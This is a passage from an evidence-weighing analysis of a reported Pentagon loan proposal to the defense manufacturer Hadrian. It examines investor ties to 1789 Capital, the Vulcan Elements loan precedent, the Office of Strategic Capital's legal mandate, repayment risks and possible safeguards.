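The Navy contract covers "non-recurring engineering across three facilities", according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). Non-recurring engineering usually means one-off work, such as designing a production line and getting it to run. The $900 million is therefore mainly for creating factories, and is probably not an order for a set number of submarine parts. Besides the Alabama plant, the project includes a foundry for cast and forged metal parts, according to a Hadrian press release quoted by the conservative site RedState (2026).

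Accounts differ on what the project's full $2.4 billion covers. Hadrian (2026) called the Alabama plant alone a "$2.4 billion public-private facility", but Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* describes a $2.4 billion partnership that will produce all three factories. If Defense Daily is right, the average is $800 million per factory, well below the $1.25 billion that the proposed loan would provide for each of a dozen factories.

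The Navy's share comes from the same July 2025 budget law that expanded OSC's lending. Navy Secretary John Phelan (2026) acknowledged this at the opening of the Alabama plant, saying that Congress had "cleared a path" and the Navy had "set the requirement". As far as is publicly known, it was the Navy that chose Hadrian.

The remaining $1.5 billion is private capital. Hadrian probably did not have all of it when the plant opened, since investors had valued the company at only $1.6 billion in January. It must have been counting on later fundraising, loans or partners. In August it raised $1.37 billion from investors including 1789, so 1789's money may be helping Hadrian meet its side of the Navy deal.

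Hadrian was one of several newcomers to win naval work around that time. In *New shipbuilding entrants secure US navy work commitments*, Fabey also reports a subcontract for Hanwha Philly Shipyard and says Navy officials had spent the past year calling for more suppliers beyond the traditional yards. That policy would have helped a company like Hadrian with or without political connections.

HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the competition for Hadrian's Army award as "full & open", meaning that any qualified company could bid, but the Army received only one offer. Perhaps few companies could do the work, others disliked the terms, or the Army wrote requirements that suited Hadrian. A single bid isn't strong evidence of favoritism, because it also happens with routine work. The entry just before Hadrian's in the Department of War announcement, for example, is a $46 million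 cleaning contract that drew one bid.

The Army had plans for the Red River depot before it hired Hadrian. *Army Under Secretary visits Red River, eyes SkyFoundry future* (Brown, 2025) describes a senior official's tour of a future drone assembly facility there three months before the award. *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (U.S. Army, 2026) calls Hadrian's contract the first phase of the project, so more work may follow.

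Under a firm-fixed-price contract, Hadrian normally has to absorb any cost overrun. The expected completion date is 16 March 2027, so the Army should soon have some evidence of whether Hadrian can deliver a factory on time and within a set budget. That evidence would also be useful to OSC, since Pentagon staff have doubts about how fast the company can expand.

Five Republican members of Congress joined Phelan at the Alabama opening, including Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. The other four represent Alabama, where Hadrian expects to employ more than 1,000 people, so their attendance is unsurprising. Power said the Trump administration had made the investment possible, according to Railway Supply, a trade site relaying a local news report, but contractors often thank whichever administration is in office.

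It is unclear how much government work Hadrian had won before July 2025, when 1789 first invested in it. Parts makers often work as subcontractors to larger defense companies, so a list of Hadrian's direct federal awards could understate its military business. If Hadrian already had an established record with the Army or Navy, 1789's influence would be a less likely explanation for the 2026 contracts.

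The best hint that the effort began before 1789 Capital's investment comes from Representative Robert Aderholt of Alabama, who called the plant's opening "years in the making", according to the Office of Congressman Robert Aderholt's *Congressman Aderholt Joins U.S. Navy Secretary and Alabama Delegation* (2026). Taken literally, this means the effort began well before the investment, which came only eight months before the ceremony. But politicians speak loosely at ceremonies, and Aderholt may have meant the search for a new use for the former railcar works.

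### David Lorch and Steve Feinberg

Lorch has been OSC's director since November 2025. He is also a senior adviser to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, according to the Department of War's *David Lorch*. Feinberg took office on 17 March 2025 and oversees the department's day-to-day management, according to the Department of Defense's *Stephen A. Feinberg*.

Both men worked at Cerberus Capital Management, which Feinberg founded in 1992. Cerberus is a private equity firm, meaning it typically buys whole companies or large stakes in them. According to Cerberus, Lorch began his career there, spent 12 years at another private equity firm, Kohlberg & Company, and returned in 2022. He then invested in companies whose technology could make supply chains more secure.

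That experience is relevant to running OSC, which lends to many businesses of the same kind. But Lorch has worked at Feinberg's firm twice and advises him in government, so he might find it hard to refuse a loan that Feinberg wanted. Feinberg's view of the Hadrian proposal is not public.

Feinberg had critics before the loan talks became known. In *The Pentagon Buyout King*, Groz (2026) reports accusations that Feinberg's "Wall Street playbook" has brought cronyism and waste to the Pentagon. Groz also recounts how Cerberus borrowed heavily to buy the carmaker Chrysler, which went bankrupt after the 2008 crash and needed a federal rescue. This history is a reason to look closely at how Feinberg judges large industrial debts, but it does not connect him to Hadrian.

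No publicly known record links either man to Hadrian or 1789. Lorch's official biography mentions neither company, and Cerberus did not lead any of Hadrian's three most recent financings. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because official biographies rarely list personal investments and Hadrian does not publish a full shareholder list. The financial disclosure forms that senior officials file would be better evidence, but they might not reveal Hadrian shares held indirectly through a private fund that did not disclose its holdings.

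There are also no known reports that Peter Navarro, the White House aide who reportedly intervened for Vulcan Elements, did the same for Hadrian. Raw Story does mention that another company 1789 backs employs the spouse of Trump's pick for Navy comptroller. The comptroller manages the Navy's budget, so the tie could matter for that company's future contracts.

### Can the order of events show influence?

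| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trump Jr. joins 1789 |
| March 2025 | Feinberg becomes deputy secretary |
| July 2025 | Congress funds the industrial-base program that later pays for Hadrian's Navy contract; 1789 first invests in Hadrian |
| November 2025 | Lorch becomes OSC director |
| January 2026 | Hadrian announces another investment that includes 1789 |
| March 2026 | Hadrian wins the Army and Navy contracts |
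| July 2026 | Power gives to Republican groups |
| August 2026 | 1789 invests again |
| November 2026 | ProPublica reports the loan talks |

Power's donations came four months after the contracts, so they can't have helped Hadrian win them unless he had promised the money beforehand. The donations could have affected the loan, but it is unknown whether he made them before or after the loan talks began.

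1789 first invested in Hadrian before the company won the contracts, in the same month that Congress provided the money the Navy later used. The timing makes it natural to suspect that 1789 helped Hadrian win them, but the budget law could have led to both the investment and the contract without 1789 influencing anyone. An investor who followed the law could see that companies making submarine parts were likely to get federal money, and could buy shares in one for that reason.

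A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 defense startups are strong and each has a 50% chance of winning a large contract, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. An investor with good judgment but no political influence backs ten of the strong startups, and on average five of them win. Of the other 90 startups, nine win on average, five of them strong and four weak. The investor's companies win 50% of the time and the others 10%. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the investor had made its companies five times as likely to win, when it had only picked strong companies.

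The earlier investments by 1789 may also have made Hadrian more attractive to the Navy simply by giving it more money. The Navy deal depended on private funding, and a better-funded company is a safer partner. Money from any other investor would have had the same effect.

None of this rules out influence, since an investor could pick the company most likely to win and also call someone in government on its behalf. 1789 says it stays out of its companies' government contracts, and the dates alone cannot confirm or disprove that.

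Comparing Hadrian with equally strong companies that have other investors would be more informative, and OSC's loans allow a crude version of this. Dewey mentions deals with six companies totaling about $4 billion, including $450 million for the drone maker Neros and $500 million for the rare-earth company Phoenix Tailings. Vulcan is the only one of the six that Dewey ties to 1789, and it accounts for about 15% of the money, so OSC doesn't appear to lend mainly to 1789's companies.

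If OSC lent Hadrian the full $15 billion, the share going to companies with 1789 as an investor would rise to about 82%. Nearly all of the increase would come from one very large loan, so it would be poor evidence that OSC generally prefers 1789's companies. Testing for such a preference would require a list of the companies OSC turned down, their investors, and OSC's reasons for rejecting them.

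## What happened when the same office lent to Vulcan Elements?

The closest precedent for the Hadrian proposal is the $620 million loan that OSC promised Vulcan Elements in November 2025, three months after 1789 Capital invested in the company. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not paid out any of the loan by early December 2026. There is evidence that a White House aide asked OSC to make the Vulcan deal, but nobody has shown that this happened with Hadrian.

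### From a $65 million round to a $620 million loan

A Harvard Business School student launched Vulcan in 2023. The North Carolina company uses metals called rare earths to make powerful magnets for drones, satellites and fighter jets. China dominates the refining of these metals, so there was a case for financing an American supplier, whoever its investors were.

Vulcan opened its first factory in March 2025, when it had raised less than $10 million. That August it raised another $65 million in a round led by the technology investor Altimeter Capital, according to *US rare earth magnet startup raises $65M to scale up production*. 1789 took part in the round, and Bloomberg Law's *Malik’s 1789 Said to Back Defense, Rare-Earth Magnet Startups* (2025) reported its stakes in Vulcan and Hadrian together, as two new investments from that summer.

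Altimeter had introduced Vulcan to 1789, according to a letter from Huffman and Garcia (2026), the senior Democrats on the House Natural Resources and Oversight committees. They write that Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, told committee staff in April 2026 that he had replied "I don't want to play that game" when Trump Jr. came up at a July 2025 meeting with 1789. The lawmakers think Maslin meant political favoritism. If so, he saw the problem before he accepted the money, but only their account of the conversation is public.

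The Department of War announced the conditional loan on 21 November 2025 in *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*. The deal paired Vulcan's loan with $80 million for ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company that was to refine the rare earths for Vulcan's magnets. The two companies expected to produce up to 10,000 metric tons of magnet material within several years. Huffman and Garcia put Vulcan's capacity that August at about 10 metric tons a year, so the plan called for roughly a thousandfold increase.

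OSC would provide about half of the $1.22 billion for Vulcan's expansion. The rest would be $50 million from the Commerce Department and $550 million in private capital, according to *Vulcan Elements, ReElement Technologies sign $1.4B rare earth magnet supply deal*.

The loan immediately raised suspicions of cronyism. Both Trump Jr.'s spokesperson and the Pentagon said he wasn't involved, and Maslin told reporters that Vulcan had received no political favoritism.

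### Navarro's request

On 28 May 2026 Faturechi, who later co-wrote ProPublica's article on Hadrian, reported that the request for the loan had come from Peter Navarro, the president's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing. OSC staff learned of the request in September or October 2025, before David Lorch became the office's director. It is unclear how Navarro delivered it, or whether he presented it as an order or a recommendation.

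A Pentagon official told Faturechi that OSC was considering dozens of companies at the time and that Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated. Another person, who worked on the loan, said that the office usually vets companies for many months but that staff worked late nights to finish this deal in weeks. The person described a White House call with the message "We have to get this done".

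The evidence for Navarro's role is stronger than for the other claims. Faturechi based that finding on Pentagon records as well as interviews, and called the records "quite explicit" in an NPR interview transcribed in KBIA's *White House asked Pentagon to loan money to a company* (2026). The claims about the unusual speed and the lack of similar requests each depend mainly on one unnamed person.

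Navarro and Trump Jr. are close friends. Trump Jr. visited Navarro in prison while Navarro was serving a sentence for defying a congressional subpoena, and Navarro dedicated a book to him and others. About a week before Vulcan announced the loan, Trump Jr. had Navarro on his streaming show and encouraged his nearly 2 million subscribers to buy the book. They discussed rare earths but did not mention Vulcan.

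The friendship gives Navarro a possible motive, but he also had an ordinary policy reason. He had often spoken publicly about China's control of rare earths, and China had restricted exports of some of them that year. How suspicious his choice looks depends on how many other companies he could have picked. The list of companies OSC was considering isn't public, but suppose it had 40 names and only Vulcan had money from Trump Jr.'s firm. A random choice would have landed on Vulcan one time in 40. If Navarro wanted a magnet maker and only four of the 40 made magnets, a random choice among those four would have landed on Vulcan one time in four.

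Under President Biden, OSC had an open application process. People who have worked with the office told Faturechi that its new leaders rely more on their personal networks. In such a system, a recommendation from someone in government is less unusual, but it is also harder to check whether a better company was passed over.

### What the denials cover

The White House did not deny that Navarro made the request. Its spokesperson said that the president's whole team, including Navarro, was working with industry to secure critical mineral supplies "at Trump Speed". The Pentagon said that "no company receives preferential treatment" and that political connections do not affect its funding decisions. It defended the pace as a balance between "lightning speed" and "rigorous diligence".

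1789 said it had played no role in the loan and had not known about it before it became public. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said that Trump Jr. does not talk to federal officials about companies he has invested in, had not spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and had "no knowledge about how this deal came together".

Everything 1789 and Trump Jr. say could be true even if Navarro wanted to help his friend, since he could have learned of 1789's stake from press reports in August. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks officials may favor companies linked to Trump Jr. without anyone asking. *Feds Waived Rules to Pay Trump Jr.-Linked Firm Millions* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "People don't want to upset the president's kids." That is a reason for concern about any company with Trump Jr. as an investor, but it isn't evidence about what Navarro was thinking.

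ProPublica reported that Navarro called the story "fake news on steroids". In July, however, he told Reuters that he had advocated for the Vulcan and ReElement package to build up domestic supply chains. He has not publicly confirmed that he started the deal. Reuters could not establish whether Trump Jr. had any role.

### How much Vulcan's value rose

Vulcan was worth about $200 million near the time 1789 invested, according to the Bloomberg estimate that Faturechi cites, and around $2 billion after the loan announcement. Huffman and Garcia value it at $250 million in the August round. Both early figures may be right, because the $250 million may include the $65 million of new cash. Without that cash, Vulcan would have been worth $185 million, which is close to Bloomberg's estimate.

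Investors soon bought shares at roughly the higher valuation. Axios (2026) reported in March that Vulcan was raising $550 million at a valuation of $2 billion. By 2 April it had raised $430.7 million of a $545 million offering, according to Innolope's *Vulcan Elements Holdings Corp*, a summary of a regulatory filing. The offering is almost equal to the private contribution in the November plan, so investors had probably supplied most of that money by then.

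The tenfold rise may overstate what 1789 gained. If the $2 billion valuation includes the $550 million of new cash, the older shares were worth $1.45 billion, or 5.8 times the August figure of $250 million. If it excludes the cash, and Vulcan started at $200 million, they rose tenfold. 1789's shares were therefore worth roughly six to ten times what it had paid, on paper. The loan probably explains part of that increase, though investors may also have expected higher demand for American magnets.

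Some of the lawmakers' figures are too low. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), five Democrats wrote that the loan was worth "twice Vulcan Elements' entire valuation". The loan was 3.1 times the $200 million estimate and about 2.5 times the $250 million one.

In a later letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators put the increase in Trump Jr.'s investment at "as much as 90 percent", but a tenfold rise is a gain of 900%. They may have calculated profit as a share of the new value, which would be 90%. They also treat the investment as Trump Jr.'s own, although 1789 made it.

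### The lawmakers' letters

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Mazie Hirono and Representatives Jason Crow and Mike Levin wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, on 2 June. They asked whether Navarro had contacted the Pentagon about Vulcan, at whose direction, and whether the president knew. They also asked about any White House contacts over other companies in which 1789 or the president's sons had a stake, and requested answers by 16 June. Navarro responded in a text message to ProPublica: "Staggering level of hyperbole. More fake news".

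On 30 July Senators Adam Schiff, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Lorch at OSC. They asked him to preserve records, name every White House official who had contacted his staff about Vulcan, and disclose the exact terms of the loan. They also asked which OSC employees Trump Jr. had interviewed or recommended, because he has acknowledged helping to screen candidates for senior Pentagon jobs. If any of those people had negotiated the loan, Trump Jr. would have had a connection to it that did not involve Navarro. The senators wanted answers by 28 August.

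Huffman and Garcia wrote to Maslin on 11 August that ProPublica's findings contradicted his assurance, at a meeting in April, that Vulcan had received no favoritism. That is a little unfair to Maslin, who may not have known about Navarro's request. But they also wrote that he had promised four sets of documents at the meeting, including the loan agreement and Vulcan's anti-corruption policy, and had still not provided them. They asked how large 1789's stake was.

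No published reply to any of these three letters is known. The Pentagon did answer an earlier letter that Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Andy Kim sent in January. It said its conflict-of-interest review "is limited to screening contracting employees' financial disclosure forms", according to Public Trust Tracker's *$620M Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements* (2026). Such a review would miss an investment by the president's son unless a contracting employee held the same investment.

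The Democrats could not force anyone to answer the letters because they were in the minority. In March, Republicans on a House subcommittee had blocked a motion to subpoena Trump Jr. over the loan. Jamie Raskin's later request to 1789 for records also covers Vulcan.

### What has happened to the money

Staff hurried through the review before the conditional commitment, and OSC still had to make financial, legal and technical checks before paying anything.

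Those checks made officials doubt ReElement's long-term revenue forecasts and its ability to scale up its technology, and the possibility of dropping the loan led to a clash with the White House, according to *Pentagon doubts over rare earths deal provoke White House clash*. By July ReElement had stopped seeking the $80 million loan. Administration officials told Scheyder and Renshaw that the company had struggled to satisfy the government's review. Its chief executive, Mark Jensen, said it preferred private investment to debt. Three days after Reuters reported the withdrawal, the Pentagon announced a $25 million investment in ReElement through another program.

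This matters to Vulcan because ReElement was supposed to supply its raw material. Huffman and Garcia warn that Vulcan could be left without a supplier. That is possible, but ReElement has raised private money and may still expand. Vulcan and administration officials said in July that the $620 million loan was on track. In an entry added in late October, *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), the watchdog site Follow the Grift found no report of a payment. There is no known change to the loan's size.

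Vulcan has, however, received money from the Commerce Department. The first $35 million of its $50 million award depended on Vulcan spending $50 million on specific equipment. Vulcan spent about $42 million, but the department waived the requirement and paid in full in September, according to *A Donald Trump Jr.-Linked Company Didn’t Meet Requirements for Government Money* (Faturechi, 2026). An official familiar with many similar grants called the payment "one of a kind".

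The waiver documents attribute the shortfall to more efficient equipment at a lower price, according to EconoTimes' *ProPublica Reports $35 Million Commerce Payment to Trump Jr.-Linked Vulcan* (2026). Vulcan says it came in under budget and secured twice the production capacity the award was meant to fund. If that is true, a waiver seems sensible, since making the company spend another $8 million would serve no purpose. But the department ended up covering about 83% of the equipment spending instead of the planned 70%. Keeping to 70% would have saved about $5.6 million. Vulcan says it did not ask its investors to help with the funding, and 1789's attorney says the firm had no role in Vulcan's federal applications or negotiations.

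Some of the criticism comes from outside the Democratic Party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the Vulcan and ReElement loans with a federal loan planned for Kodak in 2020. The Kodak loan looked suspicious from outside, but an inspector general later found no evidence of misconduct by officials at the agency involved.

### How Hadrian's case compares

| | Vulcan Elements | Hadrian |
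|---|---|---|
| 1789's first investment | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| Time until the loan or talks became public | About 3 months | About 16 months |
| Amount | $620 million | $15 billion reported; Pentagon disputes this |
| Loan compared with earlier valuation | 2.5 to 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Loan compared with private money already raised | At least 8 times | About 8 times |
| Who reportedly made the first approach | Navarro | Hadrian |
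| Stage | Conditional commitment | Early talks |

1789 had invested in both companies before the loans became public. Both loans also look very large compared with what private investors had put in, though for Hadrian that depends on the disputed $15 billion figure. A $5 billion loan would be less than three times the private money Hadrian had raised.

Hadrian is also a far more established company than Vulcan was. Vulcan had about 30 employees when 1789 invested, while Hadrian has four sites and a Navy contract worth up to $900 million. That makes it more plausible that OSC noticed Hadrian without help from the White House.

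No published record shows the White House starting the Hadrian proposal. A White House official says that Hadrian approached the Pentagon. Faturechi worked on both stories with access to Pentagon records for each, and he would almost certainly have reported a request like Navarro's if he had found one. The lack of such a report is only weak evidence that there was no request, because Navarro's role was reported six months after Vulcan's loan was announced, and the Hadrian talks have been public for less than two weeks.

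The Vulcan case also makes the general denials about Hadrian less informative, because the Pentagon, 1789 and Trump Jr. issued similar denials about Vulcan, and Navarro later acknowledged that he had advocated for that deal.

ReElement's withdrawal is somewhat more reassuring. Pentagon staff had doubts about its ability to expand, much as they do about Hadrian's, and its loan fell through despite White House support. But the doubts emerged after OSC had announced the loan, which was for only $80 million. Backing out of a multibillion-dollar commitment to Hadrian would be much harder.

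## Does the proposed loan fit the office's mandate and protect public money?

According to the legal text in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital*, OSC may lend only for technologies that fall within 34 categories listed by Congress and do not "solely" have defense applications. The list includes advanced manufacturing and autonomous mobile robots, so Hadrian's automated machining fits easily. Munitions are not a separate category. The harder questions are how military the factories can be, how much private money must accompany the loan, and whether Hadrian could repay it without extra help from the Pentagon.

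### How much civilian use is enough?

Under the law, the technology must have a civilian use. That test is easier to pass than the ban on projects with only military uses that press accounts usually describe. The law doesn't define "technology." If the word means Hadrian's robots and software, they qualify even if every part from the new factories goes to the military, because a robot cell that cuts missile parts can also cut satellite parts. But if it means a particular production line, such as one that fills warheads with explosive, there may be no civilian use.

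The law also doesn't set a minimum share of civilian work. Read literally, it requires only one real civilian application. The Pentagon document says the factories could shift to commercial work, which seems to go beyond what the law requires, but the document doesn't commit Hadrian to finding any civilian customers.

Under so literal a reading, the ban would exclude very little, because almost any military technology has some conceivable civilian use. The reading is also far from the original purpose of the Office of Strategic Capital, which said in its investment strategy for fiscal 2024 that it focused on "component-level technologies with broad commercial application". A dozen factories for munitions and drones are a different kind of project. A former official complained that some senior leaders want to use the office as "a pot of money for deals that exceed its mandate", Raw Story reported.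 The office's original purpose supports that complaint better than the wording of the law does.

OSC had already moved in this direction before the Hadrian talks became public. Dewey cites the office's commitments to the drone makers Neros and Performance Drone Works as examples of loans to companies with little commercial applicability. The Performance Drone Works loan is for components, which might also go into civilian drones. But the Department of War's announcement names no civilian buyers, and one official there praises the "lethal capabilities" that the loan will help deliver.

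Hadrian probably has a better claim to be dual-use than either drone company, since its machines can make parts for many industries. Its current business may be less varied, because Faisal writes, without giving a source, that the federal government is effectively its only major customer. If the drone loans met the legal test, Hadrian's very likely would too, but OSC's past decisions don't prove that it has read the law correctly.

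Once OSC signs a loan, it may be too late to argue in court that the loan breaks OSC's lending rules. Since December 2025, the law has treated every loan agreement the director signs as "conclusively presumed" to comply with those rules. An earlier version of the law, in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, has no such clause. OSC also has up to 30 days after making a loan to notify the congressional defense committees. The best chance to enforce the limits is therefore before signing, while the Pentagon is still deciding.

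### The rule on private money

When OSC makes a direct loan, the law requires at least 80% of the total capital for the "specific technology" to come from non-federal sources, a stricter rule that has received much less attention. If "total capital" means the cost of the project, a project with a $15 billion loan would have to cost at least $75 billion, with at least $60 billion coming from private investors or other non-federal sources. That $60 billion is more than 30 times what Hadrian is known to have raised.

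OSC doesn't seem to apply the rule that way. Under the Vulcan Elements plan, the federal government would provide about 55% of the $1.22 billion for the expansion. OSC may count other companies' private spending on the same technology, or it may rely on an exception elsewhere in the law. The 80% rule would hardly limit the Hadrian loan if all private investment in automated manufacturing counts, but it would rule out a loan of anything like the reported size if only money for these factories counts.

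### The limit on expected losses

OSC's $1 billion appropriation for covered technologies must also pay for the expected cost of its loans. If officials expected a $15 billion loan to cost the government about 6.7% of the amount lent, that loan alone would use up the appropriation.

That is not a high figure for a young company. If officials put the chance of default at 20% and expected to recover 60% of the money afterward, the expected loss would be 8%, or $1.2 billion, ignoring interest. OSC would then have to lend less, find a safer borrower or get more money from Congress.

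Congress provided another $97.8 million for fiscal 2026, which can support no more than $4.4 billion in loans and other assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon has asked for far more for fiscal 2027, including $20 billion in mandatory funding. If Congress approved that request, expected losses would no longer be much of an obstacle.

Until then, officials who want the loan have a reason to judge Hadrian safe. They could make it look safe by assuming that the Pentagon will buy most of what the new factories produce.

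### Lending to a company and then buying from it

The government would lend Hadrian public money to expand and then presumably give it contracts, and Hadrian could use the income from those contracts to repay the loan, as Faturechi and Davis explain. Former Defense Department officials object to this interdependence, saying it could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers.

The real terms aren't public, so the table uses invented ones. It assumes a 5% interest rate, equal annual payments, and 20 cents of every dollar of Hadrian's sales available for the debt after wages, materials and other costs.

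| Loan | Repayment period | Annual payment | Total repaid | Annual sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 20 years | $1.20 billion | $24.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $15 billion | 30 years | $0.98 billion | $29.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| $15 billion | 50 years | $0.82 billion | $41.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $5 billion | 20 years | $0.40 billion | $8.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

Under the first set of terms, Hadrian would need $6 billion in sales every year. Its Navy and Army awards together are worth at most $980 million across all years.

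The arrangement could be sound even if most of the $6 billion came from the Pentagon. If the military needed the parts it bought and paid the same price that other suppliers charge, Hadrian would be repaying the loan from real earnings. Banks also lend to defense contractors on the basis of government orders.

The Pentagon could pay Hadrian too much or order too much from it to protect the loan. Suppose it paid 5% more than a fair price on $6 billion of parts a year. The extra $300 million would cover a quarter of Hadrian's annual loan payment. After 20 years, OSC could report that Hadrian had repaid everything with interest, even though the Pentagon had overpaid for the parts by $6 billion.

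The loan could also make it harder to change suppliers. After five years of payments on the same terms, Hadrian would still owe about $12.5 billion. If a competitor then offered the same parts for 10% less, the Pentagon could save $600 million a year by switching, but doing so might bankrupt its own borrower. The Pentagon would therefore be tempted to keep buying from Hadrian to protect the loan, and Hadrian would know this when negotiating prices. A bank couldn't protect its loan this way, because it doesn't buy missile parts.

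The guidance the former officials have in mind is probably Circular A-129, the White House budget office's policy on federal lending. Under it, agencies should check that borrowers can repay, normally keep the loan term shorter than the useful life of whatever the loan pays for, and avoid putting the government's claim behind those of other creditors.

OSC's law has some similar protections. The office must consider a project's creditworthiness and have a rating system that gives "reasonable assurance of repayment". In a bankruptcy, its claim cannot rank behind those of other investors in the borrower's debt, unless the director waives that rule to reduce the risk to repayment. But the law also allows loans of up to 50 years, which is longer than most factory robots will remain useful.

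The minimum interest rate is another weak point. OSC must normally charge at least what the US Treasury pays to borrow for a similar period. At that minimum, Hadrian would cover the government's borrowing costs but pay nothing extra for the risk of default. The director can set a lower rate if the defense secretary decides the project is vital to national security.

OSC's law does not forbid a company from repaying its loan with money from government contracts. The former officials' objection is therefore stronger as a warning about bad incentives than as a claim that the loan would be illegal.

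### Could Hadrian expand this fast?

Pentagon staff have raised doubts about whether Hadrian can expand and hire quickly enough. The company had about 700 workers in August and planned to have 2,000 a year later, according to Manufacturing Dive. That would mean adding 25 people a week, plus replacements for those who leave. Hadrian set that goal before the proposal for a dozen more factories became public.

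The Alabama plant may employ up to 1,000 people. If each of the 12 new factories needed as many, Hadrian and its partners would have to find 12,000 workers, about 17 times Hadrian's August workforce. At 300 per factory, they would need 3,600.

Hadrian's answer is its 30-day training and more automation, and it aims to automate 80% of the work in Alabama, Defense One (2026) reported. If this works, Hadrian could hire people who have never been machinists, which would remove one of the main obstacles to growth. It would help less with finding the engineers and managers who set up the factories, and Hadrian would need them at a dozen sites.

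The Alabama plant, Hadrian's largest factory, should be a good test because its parts must meet the Navy's exacting rules for submarine safety. But there are few results to judge by yet. When the plant opened in March 2026, Hadrian expected it to be producing submarine parts within a year, according to Defense Daily, so it may have delivered little so far.

The new factories would also be much bigger projects than Hadrian's earlier ones. Its factory in Mesa, Arizona, cost $200 million, while the proposed loan would provide $1.25 billion per factory, more than six times as much. The new factories may be much larger or need expensive equipment for handling explosives. In either case, Hadrian's experience in Mesa would be an imperfect guide.

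Hadrian's revenue, output and on-time delivery rate are not public. The delivery rate would be especially useful, because reliability is a large part of what the company sells. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, says that parts for rockets, satellites and drones take 8 to 12 weeks on average and that 40% of orders arrive late or have quality problems. If Hadrian could show that only 10% of its orders for similarly difficult parts had either problem, the case for expanding it would be much stronger. OSC could ask for that evidence privately, and may already have.

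### The industrial case for lending

The best argument for the loan is that the country may need far more munitions in a war than it buys in peacetime. A private investor has little reason to build a factory that will stand half empty until a war starts. The spare capacity would mainly benefit the country, so it makes sense for the government to help pay for it.

The current shortages make this a practical concern. The Pentagon has put $191 million since December 2024 into nine projects to increase production of solid rocket motors, according to Columbia Gorge News, and bought a $1 billion stake in L3Harris Technologies' missile business. It was therefore already willing to finance suppliers' factories in other ways. Hadrian could help with precision metal parts, but machining more of them wouldn't relieve a shortage of propellant or explosives.

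Cheap government finance could also lower the price of the parts. If Hadrian had to borrow $15 billion privately at 10%, instead of from OSC at 5%, its annual payment over 20 years would be about $1.76 billion instead of $1.20 billion. The difference of roughly $560 million is about 9% of the $6 billion in annual sales from the earlier example, so the military could pay that much less for the same parts if Hadrian passed on all of the saving. Part of the saving would come at taxpayers' expense, however, because they would take on the risk of default.

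Hadrian says it wants to "compete head to head with China's industrial base", The Robot Report notes, and 1789 Capital makes a similar argument for investing in the company. More American factories would help in a long war with a country that has huge manufacturing capacity. But the argument is weaker for Hadrian than for Vulcan, whose magnets depend on materials that China dominates. Many American companies can machine metal parts, and their problem is more often a lack of skilled workers and spare machines. Hadrian's automation might ease that problem even if China were not a rival.

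I expect the need for spare wartime capacity to justify some public support, but a loan is an awkward way to provide it because an idle factory earns nothing to repay the debt. The Pentagon could instead pay Hadrian a fee to keep capacity available, or give it a grant, and be open about the cost. Or the factories could do commercial work in peacetime and switch to munitions when needed. Repayment would then depend on civilian customers much more than passing the legal test does.

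It is also unclear how many of the factories depend on the loan. Hadrian already planned to use its August funding to open more factories and start making munitions. OSC has to consider whether its money would let a project start sooner, so it should not lend for any factory that private investors are about to pay for.

OSC could also spread the same $15 billion among other suppliers. It would be enough for 100 loans of $150 million, the maximum under OSC's original equipment program. If one of those borrowers failed, OSC would lose at most 1% of the money. Many small loans would take more staff time and might not produce the highly automated factories that Hadrian promises. But demand for loans from the original program far exceeded its funds.

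### Which safeguards would help?

Staged payments would best address the doubts about Hadrian's ability to expand. OSC could release $2.5 billion for two factories and hold back the other $12.5 billion until those factories met targets for hiring and for parts accepted. If they failed, taxpayers could lose at most $2.5 billion in principal. Hadrian would also avoid paying interest on money it wasn't using. At 5%, interest on the full $15 billion would be $750 million a year.

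Waiting for the first factories to reach full output before starting the others would cause delays and do little for current shortages. OSC's authority to make new loans also expires on 1 October 2028. Putting all the stages in one agreement, with a right for OSC to stop paying if Hadrian missed its targets, would therefore be safer than relying on another loan later. A reasonable compromise might be to release more money once the first factories delivered acceptable parts, without waiting for full production.

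Collateral would reduce the loss if Hadrian defaulted. OSC could take the first claim on the new buildings and machines. If a separate company borrowed the money, OSC could also require Hadrian to guarantee the debt. General-purpose machine tools would be easier to sell than equipment for a particular missile. But even good collateral wouldn't stop the Pentagon from overpaying Hadrian to keep it in business.

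Requiring private investment alongside the loan would address the complaint that shareholders could keep most of the gains while taxpayers bore most of the losses. There is a precedent in the Alabama project, which combined about $1.67 of private capital with every dollar from the U.S. Navy. At the same ratio, a $15 billion loan would need $25 billion of private money. Hadrian could hardly raise that much now, which is a good argument for a smaller loan.

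Private investors should also take losses before OSC does. If investors supplied $5 billion in equity for a $20 billion project, OSC lent the rest, and the project later sold for $12 billion, the investors would lose their $5 billion and OSC would lose $3 billion. If the $5 billion were instead a loan to be repaid before OSC's, those lenders would get all their money back and OSC would lose $8 billion.

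None of these measures would fully solve the problem of the Pentagon being both lender and customer. Purchasing officials would also need to choose suppliers without regard to the loan, through real competition where possible. OSC could also test whether Hadrian would survive losing a third of its expected military orders, and lend less if it wouldn't.

Outsiders would currently find it hard to check any of this. OSC must report to Congress each year on its lending, but the report doesn't have to be public. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider requiring a public database of the office's loans. In Hadrian's case, such a database would be most useful if it also listed each borrower's Pentagon contracts, so that anyone could compare what the company repaid with what the department had paid it.

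## Is there a conflict of interest, and do any rules forbid it?

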